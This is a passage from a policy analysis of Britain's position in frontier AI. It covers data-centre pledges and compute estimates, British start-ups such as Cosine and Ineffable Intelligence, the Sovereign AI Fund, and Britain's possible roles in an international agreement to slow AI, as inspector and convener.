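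In November 2025 the government also promised cheaper electricity to data centres in zones where extra demand would help the grid. Scotland and northern England often have more wind power than the lines to the south can carry, so the system operator pays wind farms to switch off. A data centre nearby can use some of that power. The largest discount, for Scotland, was about £24 a megawatt-hour. That would save a 50-megawatt site around £10 million a year and close about an eighth of the gap between average British and American prices.

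Growth Zones would have been more useful to Nscale, whose Essex site is outside them, than to OpenAI, which paused Stargate UK even though Cobalt Park was in one. The policy can probably attract more data centres for customers who want their data in Britain, but it does not make Britain a cheap place to train a frontier model. Local opposition may be another obstacle. Kirkwood notes that public opinion is largely against the building programme.

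### What full delivery would have given Britain

Nvidia's 120,000 chips would have been a large addition to Britain's computing power, though not to the world's. If all of them were GB300s, the model planned for Loughton, each would do about two and a half times as much work as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The table converts the pledges to H100-equivalents and assumes 40 per cent efficiency, as for Isambard-AI.

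| Machines | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat the training of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton | 23,040 | About 58,000 | 8 months |
| Stargate UK at full size | 31,000 | About 78,000 | 6 months |
| All of Nvidia's British pledge | 120,000 | About 300,000 | 7 weeks |
| Colossus 2, one American site | Mixed | About 1.1 million | 2 weeks |

The whole pledge would have equalled a little over a quarter of Colossus 2. The total would probably have been lower, since some of the chips might have been older models. Britain had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, so full delivery would have more than doubled its stock. Britain's share of the world total would have grown much less, or not at all, because other countries were also expanding quickly.

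In theory, 300,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train a 2025 frontier model in under two months, but these chips would have been divided among many sites and several owners. Training one model across distant sites, as Google does, requires very fast connections between them and software designed for the purpose. The owners would also have had to stop serving their customers for weeks, which no British company or minister would have had the right to require.

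Microsoft would have decided how to use the machines at Loughton, although Nscale is British and would have run the site. An owner cannot normally take back rented chips during a lease. OpenAI would have controlled its models on Stargate UK, including who could use them and when to replace them. Google decides what runs at Waltham Cross. British customers could have rented time on many of these machines, but they can already rent time on American ones.

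The economic benefits are modest for the sums involved. Nscale expected the £2 billion investment in Loughton to create 250 permanent jobs, or one for every £8 million. Construction would have employed more people for a few years, and the local council would have collected business rates. Most of the money would have gone abroad to pay for chips. Running a data centre also teaches British engineers useful skills, but not those needed to design a frontier model.

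### Whether machines on British soil are leverage in a crisis

Britain has more legal power over a data centre in Essex than over one in Indiana. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition property if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. Parliament must approve the regulations within a week, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Losing access to a model would probably not meet the threshold by itself, but a cyber-attack that Britain could not fight without AI might. Parliament could also pass a special act, as it did for British Steel.

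Requisitioned chips would be useful even without their owner's models. Ten GB300s have enough memory for one copy of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, so Loughton could have held about 2,300 copies, compared with about 180 on Isambard-AI. Loughton would therefore have been a much better reserve for hospitals, banks and cyber defence teams during an American cut-off. This is the best argument for having the machines in Britain, whoever owns them, because a foreign government can block the next shipment of chips more easily than remove those already installed.

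The machines might also make a cut-off less likely. If an American export order forced a company to remove its best models from its British data centres, it could be left with underused, expensive equipment and so have a reason to lobby against the order. But a company with many British customers would lobby anyway, wherever its machines were. It could also use the British chips for other models or for customers in other countries.

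A data centre is harder to take over than a warehouse because the owner's engineers hold the passwords and encryption keys and may manage the machines from abroad. They could delete the model weights before officials arrived. The government could wipe the machines and install its own software, but that would take time and specialists, and Britain would still depend on American companies for repairs, updates and new chips. A requisition might supply computing power for a few months, but it would deter companies from building more data centres.

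Those consequences make seizure a poor threat for routine bargaining. Microsoft and Google could absorb the loss of their British machines more easily than Britain could replace their cloud services, which many public bodies use every day. Foreign investment can also weaken the host's position, because ministers become reluctant to upset the investors. RUSI warned in 2025 that courting American technology companies could put British regulatory power at risk. Britain's new willingness to discuss the Digital Services Tax fits that concern, although the threatened tariffs explain it more directly. The government's former data officer, quoted by TechInformed, worried instead that Britain was "laying the foundations of other countries' successful technologies".

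Ministers have more bargaining power before a data centre is built, when its developer wants planning permission, a place in the grid queue and cheaper electricity. They could offer these in return for the right to use a fixed share of the chips in a national emergency, at an agreed price and with the necessary keys and staff. Such a clause would be more useful than an unspoken threat to seize the building and far less likely to drive investors away. It might make Britain slightly less attractive than countries that ask for nothing, so it would work best with companies that need to be in Britain to serve British customers.

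## Whether a British-owned company could train a frontier model

American companies were to rent or own most of the large computers planned for Britain, so those computers would not have given the country a frontier developer of its own. A few young British companies want to become frontier developers, and if one succeeded, Britain would pass the ownership test.

### Cosine and Lumen Sovereign

Cosine sells AI systems that write software. On 8 June 2026, four days before the American order against Anthropic, it announced Lumen Sovereign, which it called Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Thirteen organisations, including BAE Systems, HSBC, BT and the Alan Turing Institute, agreed to help design it. They signed memoranda of understanding, not purchase contracts (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*).

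Lumen Sovereign will be a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router picks a few groups of weights, called experts, for each fragment of text. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* describes a design with about 200 experts, six active at a time. The model would have a trillion weights but use only 49.2 billion for each fragment, which would make it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

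Accounts differ on whether Cosine is training the model from scratch. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine will use its own data at every stage and will not adapt an existing open-source model. But Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) says the company will take a "known-good" design, "upcycle" it to a larger size and apply "continual pre-training". Engineers normally use both terms for work on an already trained model. In upcycling, they copy the trained parts of a smaller model to make a larger one, then train it further so that the copies specialise.

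The budget also points to a trained starting model. At 40 per cent efficiency, Cosine's 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI provide:

- 500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. Cosine's whole budget would therefore cover about 2.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a similar total number of weights, on 15.5 trillion. Cosine's budget would cover far too little text to train a competitive trillion-weight model from scratch.

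The two accounts would be consistent if Cosine had first trained a smaller model of its own, but the only earlier step in its published timetable is a round of pilot experiments. Cosine has not named the starting model in its announcements. Its existing product, Lumen Outpost, is a version of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 with extra training, according to SourceForge's *Lumen Outpost*. A British bank might be happy with such a model because nobody could switch it off. But it would be harder to describe as fully sovereign, and defence customers would want to know where the original weights came from.

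Cosine aimed to finish Lumen Sovereign in late 2026, but in late November its website still described the model as "planned", with early access for the coalition by the end of the year and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. Even on time, it would not have been a frontier model in the sense used here, because its training budget is about one seven-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. Its main attraction is that customers can run it on their own machines without an internet connection. Cosine also promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", which is true of the Bristol site but not of the American chips in it.

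### Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence is a more serious candidate. Its founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and helped create AlphaGo. In April 2026, a few months after Silver left DeepMind, the new London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It was the largest seed round, or first round of venture funding, that any European company had raised. The American firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part, according to Muvija M of Reuters.

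Frontier developers first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks. Silver wants to rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* describes the goal as AI that learns for itself instead of repeating patterns in human data.

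The approach has one famous success, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. A computer can also check a mathematical proof or test a program, so reinforcement learning has helped a great deal in mathematics and programming. But nobody has an equally reliable way to score a legal opinion or a diplomatic strategy. Ineffable could therefore build a system that is superhuman at tasks with checkable answers and still lack a general-purpose model.

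Four of the six senior people who joined Silver as "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of the four had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top professionals at the video game StarCraft II. A fifth, Alexandre Laterre, had been head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company that the German drug-maker BioNTech bought in 2023.

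Ineffable is less independent in its computing. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Google is therefore an investor in Ineffable, its computing supplier and a competitor. These ties do not give Google control of Ineffable, but an American export order to Google or Nvidia could interrupt Ineffable's work.

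The case for Ineffable as Britain's frontier developer depends on whether reinforcement learning on this scale works as Silver hopes. If it does, Ineffable could overtake companies that spend many times more. Otherwise, it will have to adopt Google's and OpenAI's methods several years after them and with much less money.

### Other laboratories with DeepMind or Meta founders

Thore Graepel, another member of the AlphaGo team, announced Metis Reasoning in October 2026. The company will be based near DeepMind in King's Cross and wants to stop AI models from inventing facts and taking unauthorised actions. Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reports that it is raising a large funding round. Graepel's record is excellent, but the company has only just appeared in public, and more reliable reasoning could be a valuable product even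 if it is not built on a new frontier model.

Ross Taylor, who worked on language models at Meta, runs General Reasoning in London. The company is much less well known than Ineffable, though Taylor has become a prominent critic of how Britain treats its AI start-ups.

Investors still want to fund DeepMind alumni. In September the former DeepMind researchers behind Emulate were in talks to raise up to $700 million from investors led by Index and Lightspeed (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Emulate works on world models, which generate simulated environments that a person or another AI system can explore. World models could become an important part of frontier AI, particularly for robots and reinforcement learning, but they cannot draft a contract or repair a program on their own.

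### What the Sovereign AI Fund can buy

Starmer's government launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British start-ups on the same terms as private venture capital firms. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* puts the normal investment at £1 million to £10 million, though the fund also advertises a maximum of £20 million. Companies can receive fast-track visas for their staff and up to a million chip-hours on public supercomputers.

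By July the fund had bought shares in Ineffable, Isomorphic Labs and Callosum, a Cambridge University spin-out that works on AI infrastructure. Six other companies, including Cosine, had received computer time but no investment, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). About thirty more were discussing access to the computers.

The table compares these sums with the $3 billion to $5 billion that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs.

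| Money | In dollars | Compared with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest normal investment, £10 million | $13 million | 0.3–0.4 per cent |
| The whole fund, £500 million | $670 million | 13–22 per cent |
| Ineffable's seed round | $1.1 billion | 22–37 per cent |
| The £20 billion that technology executives want | $27 billion | Five to nine clusters |

The computer time is generous for a small company. The largest grant, a million chip-hours, is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for nearly eight days. It provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of what GPT-4 took to train. Building and running Isambard-AI costs the state about £1.30 per chip-hour if the machine is always in use, so the grant is worth roughly £1.3 million. A company can use it to test a new method or adapt an existing model, and if the test goes well, it can show the results to private investors.

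The fund's managers want to finance new kinds of model "that don't require hyperscaler budgets", meaning those of giant cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, rather than a rival to Gemini. That is a reasonable use of £500 million. By making a hundred investments of a few million pounds each, the fund might find one unusual idea. If it spent the same money on chips, it would get a small fraction of a cluster that would be out of date within a few years.

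Other public money follows the same pattern. Saran's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026) reports that in June the government gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London, having recognised that it could not outspend the large technology companies. A separate £100 million scheme pays British start-ups to develop AI for public problems such as hospital waiting lists and cyber security. Telecompaper's *UK govt launches Sovereign AI R&D Procurement competitions* announced the scheme's first contests. These contracts may help a young company more than an investment would, because the company keeps its shares and gains a customer it can mention to others.

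In September a group of British technology executives asked the government for £20 billion of investment in sovereign AI, forty times the size of the fund, warning that the country would otherwise lose resilience and influence (Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The money would pay for several large clusters, but Google plans to spend more than that on capital projects every two months. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, urged ministers to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty. It warned that without one, Britain could become a high-value customer for other countries' AI (Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

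The Treasury announced its own plan for AI on 24 October, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, and the Budget followed within days. The Budget includes £500 million for AI testing and security, none of it for training a frontier model. British companies may win some of the testing and security work as suppliers to the state.

Burnham's reorganisation of government has also complicated the fund's management. The Cabinet Office and the business department now share responsibility for it, according to Raconteur. Liz Kendall said in January that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI, and by industry estimates the reorganisation could take up six months of that time.

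### The Turing Institute's medium-sized model

George Williamson, who runs the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said in October that Britain needed its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). In November the institute published a roadmap proposing a medium-sized open-weight British model, with a first build in late 2027. In the roadmap, the institute advises the government not to try to match American and Chinese spending.

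Cost is an obvious reason for that advice, but the institute also has doubts about scale as a strategy. In April its security research centre, CETaS, argued that future breakthroughs would probably come from combinations of techniques, including hybrid systems and specialised models, rather than from scale alone (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). The evidence so far is mixed. Developers have found many improvements that don't depend on scale, but the companies with the most computing power have usually been the first to exploit them because they can run the most experiments.

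A medium-sized model is well within Britain's means. Suppose it used 30 billion active weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before:

- 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Isambard-AI could do that in about two weeks, though preparing the data, running trial versions and correcting mistakes would take many more months. Because the machine is large enough, the work would not have to wait for the government's next AI supercomputer, whose first phase will not open until early 2028.

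It is harder to say who would use such a model, since by late 2027 anyone will probably be able to download a Chinese model that is much better at most tasks. Apart from defence users who distrust foreign weights, companies like Cosine are the most likely to use it. If Cosine started from British weights instead of Chinese or American ones, its claim to sell a sovereign product would be much easier to check.

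If the institute publishes the weights, British companies will all be able to build on the same model for free, but they will also have to compete with it. On balance, that should help firms that adapt models for particular customers and do little for a firm trying to sell its own general-purpose model.

### Did DeepMind help or hinder British rivals?

Taylor has argued that DeepMind's standing as a national champion hindered British rivals. It could have done so in at least three ways. Ministers who believed that Britain already had a frontier laboratory had less reason to fund another. Investors could see that a London start-up would have to compete with Google for good researchers. And researchers could do ambitious work at DeepMind, on Google's computers, without the risk of starting a company.

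A start-up with 100 researchers comparable to DeepMind's would need £50 million a year for pay, even at £500,000 a person, the lower estimate of DeepMind's average staff cost in London. That is five times the Sovereign AI Fund's largest normal investment. Hiring could also be slow, because Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had to wait up to a year before working for a competitor. Californian law makes such non-compete clauses unenforceable, which is one reason researchers there move so easily between companies. Parliament could restrict them in Britain at almost no cost to the taxpayer.

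It is harder to show that ministers neglected other companies because of DeepMind. British governments spent little on computing power for AI before 2023, and might have spent just as little if DeepMind had never existed.

On the other hand, DeepMind trained the founders. Silver, Graepel and most of Ineffable's senior recruits learned to run large AI projects there, and investors probably would not have offered $1.1 billion to an academic without that record. But Britain has not always benefited from this training. Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office before co-founding Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started his next AI company, Inflection, in California.

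Each argument can be right about a different period. While DeepMind was growing and had priority access to Google's computers, it kept most of its best people. Ineffable, Metis and Emulate all appeared as control of Gemini moved to California and senior researchers began to leave. A weaker DeepMind in London may therefore help British start-ups for a few years, until the supply of people it has trained begins to shrink.

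American competitors are trying to hire the same people. Anthropic's new London offices have room for 800 people, about two-thirds of the number of DeepMind staff the union hopes to represent. A researcher who leaves DeepMind can join Anthropic or OpenAI without moving house and start work on a frontier model straight away. EMEA Finance reports that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, and that many founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. More American offices in London may keep some of these people in Britain, but they would be working for American companies.

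### Could private investors pay for a frontier model?

Star researchers have reached the frontier with private money before. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and had one of the world's best models within about three years. They paid for it largely by selling minority stakes to Amazon, Google and other investors. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and trained Grok 4 two years later. Neither company began with its own data centres or a parent that could pay for them, although Musk's fortune and reputation made xAI's fundraising much easier.

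A British company could follow the same route, but it would cost more now. It would not have to buy a cluster, because it could rent one. Repeating the training of Grok 4 on H100 chips would take:

- 5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 operations per second) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $700 million. Ineffable could just about afford it, with $400 million left for salaries, experiments and everything else. But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and if the largest training runs have since grown fivefold a year, one would now cost about $7 billion at the same rent. Newer chips do the work more cheaply, which would reduce both figures.

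The final training run is also only part of the cost. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on computing, Ineffable's seed round would last about ten days. Unlike Anthropic, a newcomer has no income from customers to help pay for its next model. It can rent its competitors' public models to write code and check experiments, but not the stronger ones they keep for their own researchers.

Chinese companies are the best evidence that less money can be enough. Moonshot is only months behind the American leaders, even though China has a small share of the world's AI chips. But that share is still several times Britain's, and Moonshot has had years to build its team. The French company Mistral is a closer comparison. It began in 2023 with famous founders and strong political support, but fell short of the compute threshold that Schwab and colleagues used.

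Investors might put several billion pounds more into Ineffable if it produced a striking result. In 2025 they valued Safe Superintelligence, an American-Israeli company led by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion before it had sold anything. A British company that copied the leaders' methods would find it much harder to raise as much, because investors could back the leaders instead. A British company is therefore most likely to reach the frontier through a new method that works unusually well, but most new methods in AI don't work that well. I think the chance that a British-owned company will have one of the world's best general-purpose models by the end of 2028 is well under one in ten.

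### Whether a successful company would stay British

Ineffable sold about a fifth of the company in its seed round. If it sells another fifth in each later round, the original owners will hold 64 per cent after the second, 51 per cent after the third and 41 per cent after the fourth. The founder can keep control for longer by holding shares with extra votes, as Google's founders did. But a company that needs billions of dollars every year or two will go through several such rounds, and most of the investors who can provide that much are American or Gulf funds.

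The British state has very little say in Ineffable. The government-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, or about 0.4 per cent of the company's value. The Sovereign AI Fund has not disclosed how much it invested, but £10 million would have bought less than 0.3 per cent. Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million, according to Quartz (2026), for a stake of about 5 per cent. The government's press release calls Ineffable "anchored in Britain", but at present it is anchored there by Silver's preference for London.

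Foreign companies have often bought successful British technology companies, including DeepMind and InstaDeep. The Japanese group SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016 and the Bristol AI chip company Graphcore in 2024. Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge, but SoftBank sold some of Arm's shares to the public through a New York listing in 2023.

The next test may come from Fractile, an inference-chip designer that works in London and Bristol. In November it raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, both state investors, took part, as did Alphabet's growth fund, CapitalG. If foreign developers came to depend on Fractile's chips, Britain would gain leverage only while the company and its designs remained subject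 to British law.

Ministers could block an outright sale of either company on national security grounds, but they would find it harder to stop a buyer from hiring away its staff. For a laboratory whose main asset is a few dozen researchers, that has practically the same effect as a takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology, without buying the company. The Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could treat the deal as a merger, then cleared it.

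The government could ask for stronger rights when it invests in an AI company, such as a special share with a veto over a sale or a move of the headquarters abroad. It already holds special shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems that limit foreign ownership. Investors would pay less for a company they could not freely sell, so the founders would want something substantial in return. A £10 million investment would not be enough, but guaranteed access to a large public computer or a long government contract might be. Even those would work only while the company still needed the state's help, because a British laboratory close to the frontier would have plenty of other offers.

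## What Britain's signature would be worth in an agreement to slow AI

Governments that want to slow frontier AI by capping the size of training runs and restricting research on more capable models would first have to decide which states must sign before the agreement takes effect. A state outside it could carry on, or take in researchers whose work had become illegal at home, and the others would then gain little by slowing down. But every state on the required list gets a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI list would include Britain if it covered every state that hosts a frontier developer, but probably only the United States and China if it covered states able to build frontier models on their own.

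Neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down without the other, so the three cases below assume that China does whatever the United States does.

### If the United States signs and Britain does not

An American ban would stop Gemini work in London. It would bind Google, which controls the chips and pays for the London research, and Congress could extend it to foreign companies under American ownership, as it did with sanctions on Cuba. In 1992 John Major's government ordered businesses in Britain not to comply with those sanctions. A similar order today would leave the directors of Alphabet's British companies facing conflicting laws, but it would not restore their researchers' access to Google's computers. A trading company can keep selling to Cuba from its own warehouse, but DeepMind's London company owns almost no equipment. Britain therefore fails the ownership test, which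 matters most in this case.

The researchers could resign, however. More than a thousand skilled people in London would be looking for work that was still legal in Britain, and a British-owned company such as Ineffable could hire them. Others might arrive from California. The American government could forbid its own citizens to join them, but not British citizens. It used this power in 2022, when it stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence.

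How far these people got would depend on Britain's computing capacity. All the AI chips in the country at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, could in theory repeat the training of Grok 4 in about ten weeks. But American companies own many of them and could not rent them out for work that American law prohibited. Isambard-AI, which the British state controls, would need more than seven years.

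New chips would also be hard to get. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with a certified system of frontier regulation could import advanced AI chips. If the United States adopted it, Britain would have to choose between sheltering researchers and buying chips for its hospitals, banks and universities, and would almost certainly choose the chips.

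The greater danger is research that needs few chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a training run at the agreed limit would achieve what once took nine times as much compute. London researchers who published such methods would weaken the cap everywhere. Governments can look for large clusters using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales, but to find fifty people testing new ideas on a modest number of rented machines, they need help from the country where those people work. The United States could therefore cap training runs without Britain, but it would have trouble restricting research.

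### If Britain signs and the United States does not

A British ban would cover frontier research at DeepMind, at the London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and at British start-ups, as well as any large training run in a British data centre. It could stop only what happens in Britain, so Google would still have its model weights, its computing clusters and perhaps four-fifths of DeepMind's staff.

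If DeepMind has 1,200 to 2,000 people in London and half of them refuse to move, Google would lose 600 to 1,000 people, or 9 to 16 per cent of the laboratory. If progress were proportional to the number of staff, and Google took a year to replace those who left, Gemini would end up one to two months behind where it would otherwise have been. This rough estimate is probably too high, because many of Gemini's leaders already work in California and some of the London staff work on biology or weather forecasting. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a smaller share of their people, so the frontier as a whole would advance at nearly the same speed.

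Most of the banned work would move to California, Zurich or Paris within months. DeepMind's scientific projects could stay if the law clearly distinguished them from general-purpose AI. Britain would lose tax revenue and, more seriously, much of its knowledge of frontier AI. AISI has access to unreleased models only because companies allow it, and they would have less reason to give that access to a government that had outlawed their work.

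British limits on AI training would not slow AI if developers just moved their training runs from Essex to Iowa. Supporters of acting alone might cite the Climate Change Act of 2008, which made Britain the first country with a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions. Dozens of others later passed climate laws of their own. The Act is an imperfect precedent, though, because cutting British emissions helps a little even if no other country follows.

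Parliament could instead pass a ban that took effect only when the United States and China adopted equivalent ones. That would do Britain very little harm in the meantime and would save a year or so of drafting if an agreement came suddenly. The government, however, wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from MPs for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

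### If both sign

American law would already cover Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Britain's signature would add few companies to those that had to slow down. It would add Ineffable and other British-owned laboratories, and it would prevent people from avoiding the slowdown by moving to London.

Britain's signature would also make cheating harder. A company that wanted to evade the rules might give the work to a small team in an office in Britain, where American inspectors would have no automatic right of entry. British officials could enter the office, examine its records, protect a whistleblower and prosecute a manager. The control test matters most here, but in a limited form. Britain would need the power to enforce a shared rule on its own territory, which Parliament could give it, but not the power to redirect Gemini.

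The three answers differ because the American government can regulate DeepMind through its owner, Alphabet, while the British government can regulate it only because it is based in Britain. Alphabet can move the work out of Britain, but if an American ban were in force, it would have nowhere useful to move it. British powers that are weak on their own would then become quite effective.

China might also find an American promise easier to believe if people from other countries helped check that America was keeping it. Britain is a poor choice as the only outside inspector, since it is one of America's closest intelligence partners, but it could still contribute staff to a multinational team.

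### Britain as inspector

Britain has jurisdiction over several thousand people who understand frontier AI, including those at American laboratories' London offices, British start-ups and universities. They would be valuable to an inspectorate because someone who has run a large training job knows how many chips it takes, what records it leaves and how a company might disguise it. If an agreement reduced frontier work, some of these people would need new jobs, and inspection would be an obvious choice.

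AISI already has a team of such people. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's own. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes AISI as the only body outside the United States that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

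But AISI's main skill is finding out what a finished model can do. To enforce a slowdown, inspectors would also have to check that nobody was secretly training a new one. In the scheme Belfield describes, governments would keep a register of advanced chips, each with its own identity number, and follow them from factory to data centre. Owners of large data centres would report how they used the chips, and auditors would make random visits. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip, and a late reply might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. They would learn nothing else about the computation, so companies could protect their trade secrets.

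Belfield expects an international agency to grow out of existing institutions in stages: testing frontier models, linking the national institutes that do this, agreeing safeguards at AI summits, monitoring compliance, and running trial inspections of data centres. Britain has helped with the first three. It could start trial inspections at home without waiting for a treaty, by letting engineers try to hide a training run on Isambard-AI while AISI tried to detect it.

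From 2007, Britain worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on ways for inspectors to confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. Inspectors of AI laboratories would face much the same problem with model weights.

The dispute of September 2026 weakens Britain's case for being an inspector, because a request from the White House was apparently enough to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Other countries would gain little from an inspector that the inspected country could shut out with a request. The agreement would have to give AISI, or an international agency using its staff, a right of access, and the United States would have to accept that right even when it was inconvenient.

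### Britain as convener

Britain's claim to be good at bringing governments together rests mainly on the Bletchley summit of 2023. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. Cavanaugh and Singer note that more than 100 experts have worked on it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 governments. The report gives negotiators a common account of the science, which they would otherwise take a long time to agree on.

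Britain has found promises harder to secure than reports. In May 2024 it and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen developers promised to test their models for dangers, protect the weights and publish plans for dealing with severe risks. The plans were due by February 2025. Campaigners then checked the results and found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. At the Paris summit that month, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration.

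Other forums now compete for governments' attention. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers several from this year. Britain can still offer the G20 as a forum when it leads that group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, in 2027. The G20 works by consensus and cannot force its members to act, so the host can choose the agenda and the draft text but not the outcome.

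### Burnham's statement of November 2026

Andy Burnham first set out these ambitions on a visit to the United Nations in September. He told reporters that Britain's relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and AISI's expertise, could make Britain an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, he promised to seek common global AI standards. In his own speech there earlier that day, Donald Trump had rejected any worldwide system for controlling AI, according to Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'*.

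Burnham went further on 30 November, telling senior MPs that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AISI wrote to him that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt his four principles, on control, openness, independent checks and public benefit, as a Manchester Compact at its November 2027 summit, though he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

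Burnham did not propose a slowdown. None of the four principles limits the size of a training run, the use of AI in AI research or the speed of either. But the principle of human control, under which people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, could require a pause if read strictly. AISI wrote in its letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If the principle and the letter are both taken seriously, developers should not build such systems until the evidence exists. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion in public, and every G20 member could sign a compact that left it out without delaying any model.

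Reactions have been mixed. Trump had already dismissed the idea in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this position leaves the White House fairly isolated, and contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the approach of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside Burnham's government. When Burnham called it "unbelievable" how much more important AI had become in four months, some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp.

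But in early September Britain and all other G20 members backed the Carolina Principles, an American initiative that favours existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Under the principles, governments should avoid creating new AI regulators and should consider the cost of delaying new products. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Florida this month. Burnham could reconcile his compact with them by relying on AISI and similar institutes, which already exist. An agreement to slow AI would be much harder to reconcile with the principles, because its purpose would be delay.

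The principles have no legal force, but they could still get in Burnham's way. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) points out that national governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. Canada said before the meeting that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety, so Burnham may find allies for stronger wording.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. The London summit of April 2009 created the Financial Stability Board, which cannot compel governments but writes standards that most of them follow. Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks, because the crisis had already happened and the American government wanted a deal. Brown also led a country with one of the world's two largest financial centres. Many of the banks in London were foreign,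 but British regulators could supervise their local subsidiaries, which held their own capital. Britain had far more power over those banks than it has over DeepMind, because DeepMind's London company has almost nothing for regulators to supervise except its staff.

### Middle powers acting together

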